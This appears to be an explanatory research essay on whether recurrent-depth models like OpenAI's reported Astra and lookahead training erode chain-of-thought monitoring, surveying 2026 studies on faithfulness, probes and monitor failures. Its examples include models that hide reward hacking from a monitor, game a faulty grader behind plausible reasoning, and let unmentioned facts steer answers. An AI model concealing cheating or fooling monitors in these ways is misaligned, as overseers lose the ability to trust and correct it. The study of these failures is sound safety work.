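*The Information*'s report of 1 September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth relied on an anonymous source. A model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, reuses a group of its layers. If *a* layers come before the loop, *b* layers are inside it, *c* come after it and the model goes round *R* times, the number of layers it runs in sequence is

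$$a + Rb + c.$$

A model with four layers before the loop, 20 inside it and four after it runs 28 layer steps if it goes through the loop once and 68 if it goes through three times. It stores only 28 layers in either case. Hashim explains that looping is commercially appealing because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

Looping adds depth at each position in the text, but a looped model still needs a written token to carry the top layer's result to the bottom layer at the next position. This makes looping less radical than latent lookahead, which feeds whole hidden states back to the model as if they were tokens. Greenblatt nevertheless wrote that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Hashim, some critics objected to even small steps that weaken monitoring because they wanted every developer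 to treat such steps as off limits.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but an overseer could still notice the effect of a twofold difference. In the earlier example of a 100-step problem, doubling the number of steps a model can do between written results more than halved the number of results it had to write.

Pachocki's limit is also relative to GPT-4, which dates from 2023. It rules out an enormous increase in depth over GPT-4, but it doesn't show how much depth changed between Astra and its immediate predecessor, which could have been shallower than GPT-4. If the predecessor had half of GPT-4's depth, for instance, Astra could be four times as deep as its predecessor and still be within the limit.

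In the same statement, which 凤凰网 printed in Chinese translation in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. The effect of those reasons is hard to separate from the effect of looping. Looping gives a model more computation for each prediction, and if that improves its predictions, perplexity falls. The resulting gain in no-CoT capability would look as if it came from general capability, even though the architecture had produced part of it.

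### What it means to be above the trend

Critics reply to OpenAI that Astra's monitorability fell more than the trend in capability predicts. The strength of this objection depends on which trend they mean.

A trend over time can break simply because pretraining speeds up. At the new rate that Cotra and colleagues report, log-perplexity fell by about 0.09 between February and September 2026, which would have taken roughly four years at the old rate. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in no-CoT capability to September 2026 would therefore have underestimated that capability, even if perplexity fully determined it.

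The UK AI Security Institute found that some of the properties behind successful monitoring are weakening faster than it had anticipated. According to Taylor and colleagues, the institute had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. The institute's surprise also doesn't point to a cause other than general capability, because the steep fall in perplexity was only a few months old at the time of the warning.

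A trend against perplexity is more informative, because it shows whether Astra can do more without writing than its perplexity predicts. OpenAI fitted its line to data that included Astra, and Astra appears to be on trend. But including an unusual model in the fit moves the line toward that model. Suppose that four older models solve 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of problems as their log-perplexity falls in equal steps, and that a fifth model, one step further on, solves 90%. A line fitted to the first four predicts 50% for the fifth, a gap of 40 points. A line fitted to all five predicts 74%, which reduces the gap to 16 points.

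draganover therefore refitted the line without Astra. By Barlark's account, GPT-6 Astra came out about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. The standard deviation here describes how far the earlier models typically fall from the line. If it were two percentage points, 6.6 standard deviations would be about 13 points.

This is the best public evidence that something besides perplexity increased what Astra can do without writing, but it is less certain than 6.6 standard deviations would normally suggest. The latest models have much lower perplexity than earlier ones, so the refit extends the line beyond most of the data used to fit it. If the true relationship curves upward there, a model could be far above the straight line because of its lower perplexity alone. A curve is plausible on multi-step problems because raising a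 model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of ten-step problems it solves from 11% to 60%.

Even if the gap is real, several things could have caused it. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate, and OpenAI's own study found that architecture can improve no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training data may also have changed between the models. People outside OpenAI don't know which training objectives it used, so Astra's position above the line isn't evidence for or against a lookahead objective.

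### Why model generations can't separate the causes

Suppose that no-CoT accuracy *K* depends on log-perplexity ℓ and on the number of tokens *H* that the objective covers:

$$K = a - b\,\ell + c\,H.$$

Here *b* is the effect of better prediction, and *c* is the separate effect of looking further ahead. Now suppose that each new generation lowers log-perplexity by 0.1 and extends the horizon by one token, and that accuracy rises by 10 percentage points each time. The data then show only that

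$$0.1\,b + c = 10.$$

This holds if *b* is 100 and *c* is zero, in which case the horizon has no effect. It also holds if *b* is zero and *c* is 10, in which case the horizon accounts for the whole effect, or if the two contribute equally. More generations that follow the same pattern wouldn't help, however precisely researchers measured them. Separating *b* from *c* requires models that change one quantity and not the other.

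Real data are less regular, but the problem is similar. MTP spread among open models after DeepSeek-V3 was released at the end of 2024, while training data improved and the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an exception because it drops MTP, but it also differs from other models in ways besides its objective, so it can't support an estimate of the objective's effect on its own.

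Matching models on perplexity alone would not remove these other differences. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Log-perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall.

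Much of that increase probably comes from better post-training, but release date is a proxy for everything that changed over the period, including the spread of MTP. The index also measures general performance, not what models can do without writing out their reasoning, so Ivanov's result can't show how much no-CoT capability rises at a fixed perplexity.

OpenAI's older models suggest that the no-CoT horizon can rise with little change in perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Redwood estimated that the no-CoT horizon of leading models doubled about once a year over a longer period that includes those three years. If OpenAI's models roughly kept up with that pace, lower perplexity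 can't explain most of the rise in their no-CoT horizon before 2026.

However, a change of tokenizer may have hidden some improvement. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer treats "chocolate" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Another tokenizer splits the word into "choc", which the model gives a probability of 0.1, and "olate", which is then certain. The model predicts the word equally well with both tokenizers, but its average loss per token is 2.30 with the first and 1.15 with the second. Ivanov's figures avoid this problem because they adjust for the tokenizer. Another concern is that OpenAI tested only on code, while recent models train on more of it. Ivanov's work partly addresses this, since its results for the open models were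 much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other material.

### How an objective could act through perplexity

A lookahead objective could affect no-CoT capability in two ways. It could make the model better or worse at predicting the next token, with the usual effects on capability. It could also change what the model computes in advance without changing its average next-token prediction much, and only this would be an effect of the prediction horizon itself.

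Suppose that every reduction of 0.01 in log-perplexity adds one percentage point to no-CoT accuracy. Someone who compares a lookahead model with a next-token model and ignores perplexity could then see any of these results:

| Change in log-perplexity | Effect through perplexity | Separate effect of the horizon | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | +3 points | None | +3 points |
| +0.03 | −3 points | +5 points | +2 points |
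| +0.03 | −3 points | None | −3 points |

The largest gain is in the first row, where the horizon has no separate effect. In the second row, the longer horizon added five points, but worse next-token prediction cancelled most of them, so the gain is smaller. A raw difference in no-CoT accuracy can therefore overstate or understate the horizon's effect.

Both directions are realistic. A rise of 0.03 is about what Teoh found for standard MTP in models with 1.2 billion parameters, while Soft-MTP slightly lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity may not capture everything, though. After further training on mathematics, Teoh's standard MTP model was more accurate than the next-token model on school problems by less than one percentage point, although it had been worse at predicting text. This comparison doesn't measure dependence on the text.

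### Matching on perplexity

To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to compare models that predict the next token equally well. They could train a model with each objective, save many checkpoints, and plot no-CoT accuracy against perplexity for both. If the two curves coincide, the objective affects no-CoT capability only by changing perplexity. If the lookahead curve is higher at the same perplexity, the horizon has an effect of its own, unless another difference between the checkpoints explains the gap.

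Training data could be such a difference. A lookahead model with worse next-token prediction needs to train for longer to reach the same perplexity, so it will have seen more worked examples by then. Those examples might explain an advantage in mental arithmetic. It therefore makes sense to compare the models at equal compute too. That comparison shows the effect a developer would get by switching objectives, and the comparison at equal perplexity shows how much of the effect isn't explained by a change in next-token prediction.

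Matching models on the wrong text can remove the effect researchers are looking for. In the path-star task with two paths, a next-token model that has learned only to look up links must guess the first node, and it then gets the rest right. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69, on the first node and about zero on the others, so its log-perplexity on a four-node answer is 0.17. A model that has learned to plan the path has a log-perplexity of about zero. A next-token model could match the planning model's perplexity on this task only by learning to plan as well. Researchers should therefore match the models on ordinary text, where tokens like that first node are rare, and test no-CoT capability on separate problems.

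Perplexity can also fail as a measure of ability when models are trained on different objectives. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They are discussing whether developers should agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, and they ask what would happen if a company trained on multi-token prediction instead of next-token prediction. If looking ahead makes a model more capable than its perplexity suggests, the company could stay within the limit and still build a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning.

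Matching models on overall performance instead would again mix what a model can do internally with what it does in its written reasoning, and the comparison needs to separate the two. When OpenAI compared a small model that reasoned at length with a larger one that wrote less, the two could solve about as many problems, although the larger model did more computation in each forward pass.

The models should also have the same serial depth. This rules out comparing a looped model with an ordinary one, and it slightly complicates using MTP models that give up a trunk layer for each extra head. Any reinforcement learning should start from the matched base models and use the same problems, rewards and length limits for both. Researchers could then edit each model's written reasoning and count how many answers change, because a difference in no-CoT capability alone wouldn't show that either model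 depends less on what it writes.

Academic groups can do this with small models, but hardly at the scale of Astra. Redwood Research has proposed that companies share experiments on how architecture and training method affect chain-of-thought monitorability, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would also run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets redacted. These reviews would happen regularly, for example every six months, and cover internal prototypes near the frontier as well as released models.

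## Whether a plan held inside makes the text uninformative

Even if a controlled comparison found that lookahead models rely less on their written reasoning, an overseer might learn just as much from reading it. Several studies from 2026 are relevant, but only one small experiment among them compares training objectives.

### How early an answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain of thought at which a model's final answer becomes readable. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

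Researchers tried to predict a model's final answer at many points in its reasoning. They applied a probe to the hidden states, stopped the reasoning and made the model choose (forced answering), and had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer the model had settled on, if any. Probes that read a single position did little better than chance, but probes that pooled all the positions so far worked well. This weakens Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that answers mostly can't be read in advance, because the probes in that earlier work read one position at a time.

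On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe started with more than 90% confidence in one option. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

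They measured this by comparing how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the hidden states do. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was smaller on the harder science questions but did not disappear.

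The answer also became readable earlier in larger models. It became readable much earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1, which builds on the MTP-trained DeepSeek-V3, than in smaller models trained on R1's outputs. But R1 is about 20 times the size of the largest of them, so the difference can't be attributed to MTP.

These results are less worrying than the word "performative" suggests. The researchers told the monitor to report only what the text had established and not to solve the question itself, but an overseer who knew some history could have guessed the model's answer to the "New World Order" question without reading its reasoning. The text also gave some sign of the model's confidence. The model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization less than half as often in chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the rest).

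### Commitment partway through the text

An answer fixed halfway through the reasoning differs from one fixed before the reasoning starts. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only chains where writing had made the model much more confident of its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, asked for an answer and recorded the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B, the sentence that raised confidence the most, which they call the commitment boundary, typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next highest sentence.

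Scalena and colleagues found that the point at which a model settled on its final answer depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B reached it only after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty instead, but both findings can hold because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model could answer without writing. Difficulty still showed in the length of the reasoning, which was more than twice as long when the model first settled on a different answer.

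This is poor evidence for a hidden plan. The model's confidence jumped after it had written a particular sentence, so the text up to that point was doing necessary work. The text after the boundary is what looks redundant. To test this, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics:

| Share of numbers changed | Answers that changed, edits before the boundary | Answers that changed, edits after it |
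|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 5% |
| 50% | 73% | 28% |

The comparison is uneven because the researchers left the earlier text intact when they edited the later text, but deleted everything after the earlier text when they edited that. The intact earlier text was enough to produce the answer by itself. Errors in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers at the higher rate, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling it epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no influence on the answer.

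Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of each step in three smaller models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and recorded the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. If that preference is $m$ with clean reasoning and $m'$ with corrupted reasoning, the score is

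$$100 \times \frac{m - m'}{|m|}.$$

A score of 100 means the corruption eliminated the preference, and a negative score means the corruption strengthened it. The effect peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, at a point called the reasoning horizon, and later steps contributed little. However, the chains were short. On school mathematics, the peak came at step five of six, so only one step came after the horizon.

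The differences between models are more striking. On a set of logic problems, the average score was 84.3 for Llama, 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma 2. Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly, yet it favoured the right answer more strongly when its reasoning contained an error, so its answers didn't come from the written steps. These models are old and each task had only 100 problems, but the result shows that two models can use the same kind of text in opposite ways.

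### Why a readable answer may not be the cause

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between being able to give the correct answer when stopped early and having reached an answer that stays correct from then on. An early answer of the first kind can still change. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python. The probe put 90% on an option that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model considered Python 3, which the question had specified, and both its text and the probe's reading switched to another option.

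Even an early answer that never changes may not cause the final one, because the model may rely on its written steps instead. Ye and colleagues found an extreme case of unused information in a bracket-matching task. Probes could read the brackets' nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems.

A probe applied during the reasoning may also just detect what the model has already written. In their study of security flaws in code, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes did well, but classifiers given only the words did about as well. The researchers then removed the variation along one probe's direction from the hidden states and had the model write its analysis again. The verdict changed in 15 of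 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they used random directions instead. This is modest evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. The early-commitment studies mostly lack evidence of this kind.

### Four combinations

A text is informative if it helps an overseer work out what they want to know. OpenAI calls this monitorability, and measures it rather than how faithfully the text describes the model's internal process. An answer may or may not depend on the text, and the text may or may not be informative, and researchers have found examples of all four combinations.

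**The answer depends on the text, and the text is informative.** Overseers hope for this case. In the percentage problem from Lanham and colleagues, for example, the model's result changed to match the altered figure in its working.

Text can be informative even when the answer doesn't depend on it. The lines about survival in the blackmail scenario of Macar and colleagues are an example. An explanation that a model makes up after choosing its answer can also reveal what the answer will be.

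**Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the text, and the text is uninformative.** In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. They also rewarded the model for reasoning that a monitor judged honest. When asked what fraction of a melting snowball remained, the model reached one half in ordinary-looking steps, then answered −50. The monitor classified the solution as genuine based on those steps.

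Researchers at Google DeepMind have used experiments to defend the view that difficult problems keep a model's reasoning visible. The hardest case for this view is one where the answer depends on the text but the text is uninformative.

### Necessary reasoning that hides an influence

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used medical diagnosis to test that view in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model read a patient's details and test results, then chose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model was right less than 1% of the time if it had to answer immediately, so its reasoning couldn't have been a justification for an answer it already had.

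They then deleted one fact about the patient and compared the results. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a correct diagnosis with the fact present and $p_0$ the probability without it. The share of correct answers that must owe something to the fact is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, *R* is 0.2. A reader should then see the fact used in at least one in five correct chains of thought. In Qwen3-8B, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine", but the reasoning almost never mentioned either as a factor. On a second set of diagnosis problems, the reasoning also left out much of the influence of sex and age.

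The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have most of their influence while the model is reasoning, rather than at the very end, probably by biasing many small steps. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had produced without the fact in question, found the earliest point at which its answer had settled, and inserted the fact there while holding the hidden states over the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Macar and colleagues described a similar influence from misleading hints, which they called "nudged reasoning".

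This failure isn't caused by settling an answer early, so removing lookahead training wouldn't fix it. It also means that an overseer shouldn't be much reassured if an experiment finds that lookahead training leaves dependence on the text unchanged. Bürger and colleagues suspect that text becomes reliable only when the thing an overseer wants to detect takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, as a long deceptive plan might but a patient's sex doesn't. They tested only harmless behaviour, in models of up to 31 billion parameters, and a model that listed every fact as influential would get a perfect score on their measure.

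A monitor's success can also reveal little about the model's reasoning. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues falsely told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 selected cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the influence inside the model failed. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should state which links they have tested, from the model's computation to the text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. That seems right, and early-commitment studies that show only that a probe could detect the commitment have tested only some of these links.

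### Doubts about the measures

Researchers usually call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for this, because nobody has an independent record of the model's real reasoning. The usual metrics are proxies. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) evaluated such metrics against ground truth and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*.

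A result can also depend on who or what reads the text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint. Keywords related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. By this keyword measure, models were most open about hints that appealed to a professor's authority. In an earlier study of the same data, a language model judged the reasoning and rated those hints the least faithfully reported. Young also cites a companion study in which changing the classifier shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

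This affects the tests of causal dependence less than it might seem, because we can observe the share of answers that change after an edit without judging what the model was "really" thinking. But that share can mislead us about where the reasoning took place. A model that reads the planted 43 might write "wait, 17 + 25 is 42" and then answer 126. The test counts this as bypassing the text, although the model used the text to correct the error. If lookahead training made models better at noticing mistakes, fewer answers would change after an edit even if no reasoning had moved into the hidden states.

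Researchers studying lookahead training should therefore read the continuations as well as count the answers, and use more than one kind of test. They should also try each test on models where the right result is known, such as one deliberately trained to ignore its reasoning, because a test that can't identify that model won't detect a subtler change.

### Hidden states that are easier to read

Lookahead training might make up for some lost information in the text by making hidden states easier to read. In a 2026 experiment, small transformers moving around a grid had to track their position using only the nearby walls and their own moves. One model was trained only to predict the next token, one used NextLat, which predicts the model's own next hidden state, and two used versions of MTP. The experiment then tested how well a linear probe could recover each model's exact position from its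 hidden states.

The probe was right about 71% of the time for the next-token model and about 95% of the time for the models trained to look ahead. A more powerful probe couldn't recover the missing information from the next-token model, so the objective seems to have changed what the hidden states contained, not only how they were arranged. The gap was wider in models four times larger. NextLat did no better than MTP, which suggests the benefit comes from looking ahead in general. These results also agree with the Manhattan taxi experiment by Zhong and colleagues, where four-token training made the model's location easier to read.

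The experiment's author notes that it uses a toy task and provides no evidence about deception or hidden goals, which a model might have reason not to represent in a readable way. Training the probes also requires examples with known labels. The author hopes to use similar probes for checks such as whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action before an AI agent takes it, but has not yet tested this outside the grid.

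I think the result is both good and bad for oversight. Better information about the model's situation in its hidden states is useful to someone with a probe, but it would also let the model rely less on its text. A probe can't replace reading that text, because only people with access to the model's internals can use one, and they have to decide in advance what to look for. Someone who reads a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

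### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another possible offset is to train the model to write more informative reasoning. In October 2026, Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors proposed an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. It needs no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model to fool a particular monitor.

The model writes *n* chains of thought $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the same question *x*, each followed by an output $y_i$. The reward for attempt *i* is

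$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\ln P(y_i \mid x, s_i) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, s_k)\right],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output. This estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, given the question. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning but only 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

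The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A second term penalizes changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to stop the model from raising its reward by giving words private meanings. The researchers showed the importance of this penalty with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and to conceal this from a monitor:

| | Before | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
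|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but it rarely raised a false alarm, and far more programs worked. Much of the improvement came from the model switching to legitimate solutions rather than disclosing its cheating.

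The training also helped where pressure for short reasoning had removed information. GPT-OSS 120B recovered 56% of the monitorability it had lost on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On harder competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. In a model that nobody had deliberately degraded, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. On one safety test, balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for a monitor and from 71.4% to 80.2% for a probe.

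The evidence that answers came to depend more on the text is weaker. On a set of ethical judgments with a hint in the prompt, the share of chains containing at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The chains also more than doubled in length, and such passages made up a smaller share of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three other training methods, which do use a monitor or specific interventions, also generally raised monitorability, though its two scores sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks.

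Mutual information is an imperfect target, as Anwar and colleagues had shown in their earlier paper. If *a* is the property of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats, then

$$I(y; s \mid x) = I(a; s \mid x) + I(y; s \mid x, a).$$

The training raises the left-hand side, but the overseer needs the first term on the right. Reasoning that reveals which variable names a program will use, but nothing about cheating, raises only the second term. The two terms often rose together in practice, but nothing guarantees that they will.

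The formula also limits what the method can do about lookahead training. If all four attempts at (17+25)×3 end in a bare 126, and 126 is nearly certain after each chain of thought, the reward is close to zero whether or not the model used the written 42. A model's answers vary least on problems it can solve reliably in its hidden states, so the reward provides little training signal on those problems. It provides more when the output is a program or a long explanation. The reward also doesn't directly push a model to mention the patient's sex in the thyroid cases, because reasoning that the patient's sex has biased toward a diagnosis, without being mentioned, already predicts that diagnosis well.
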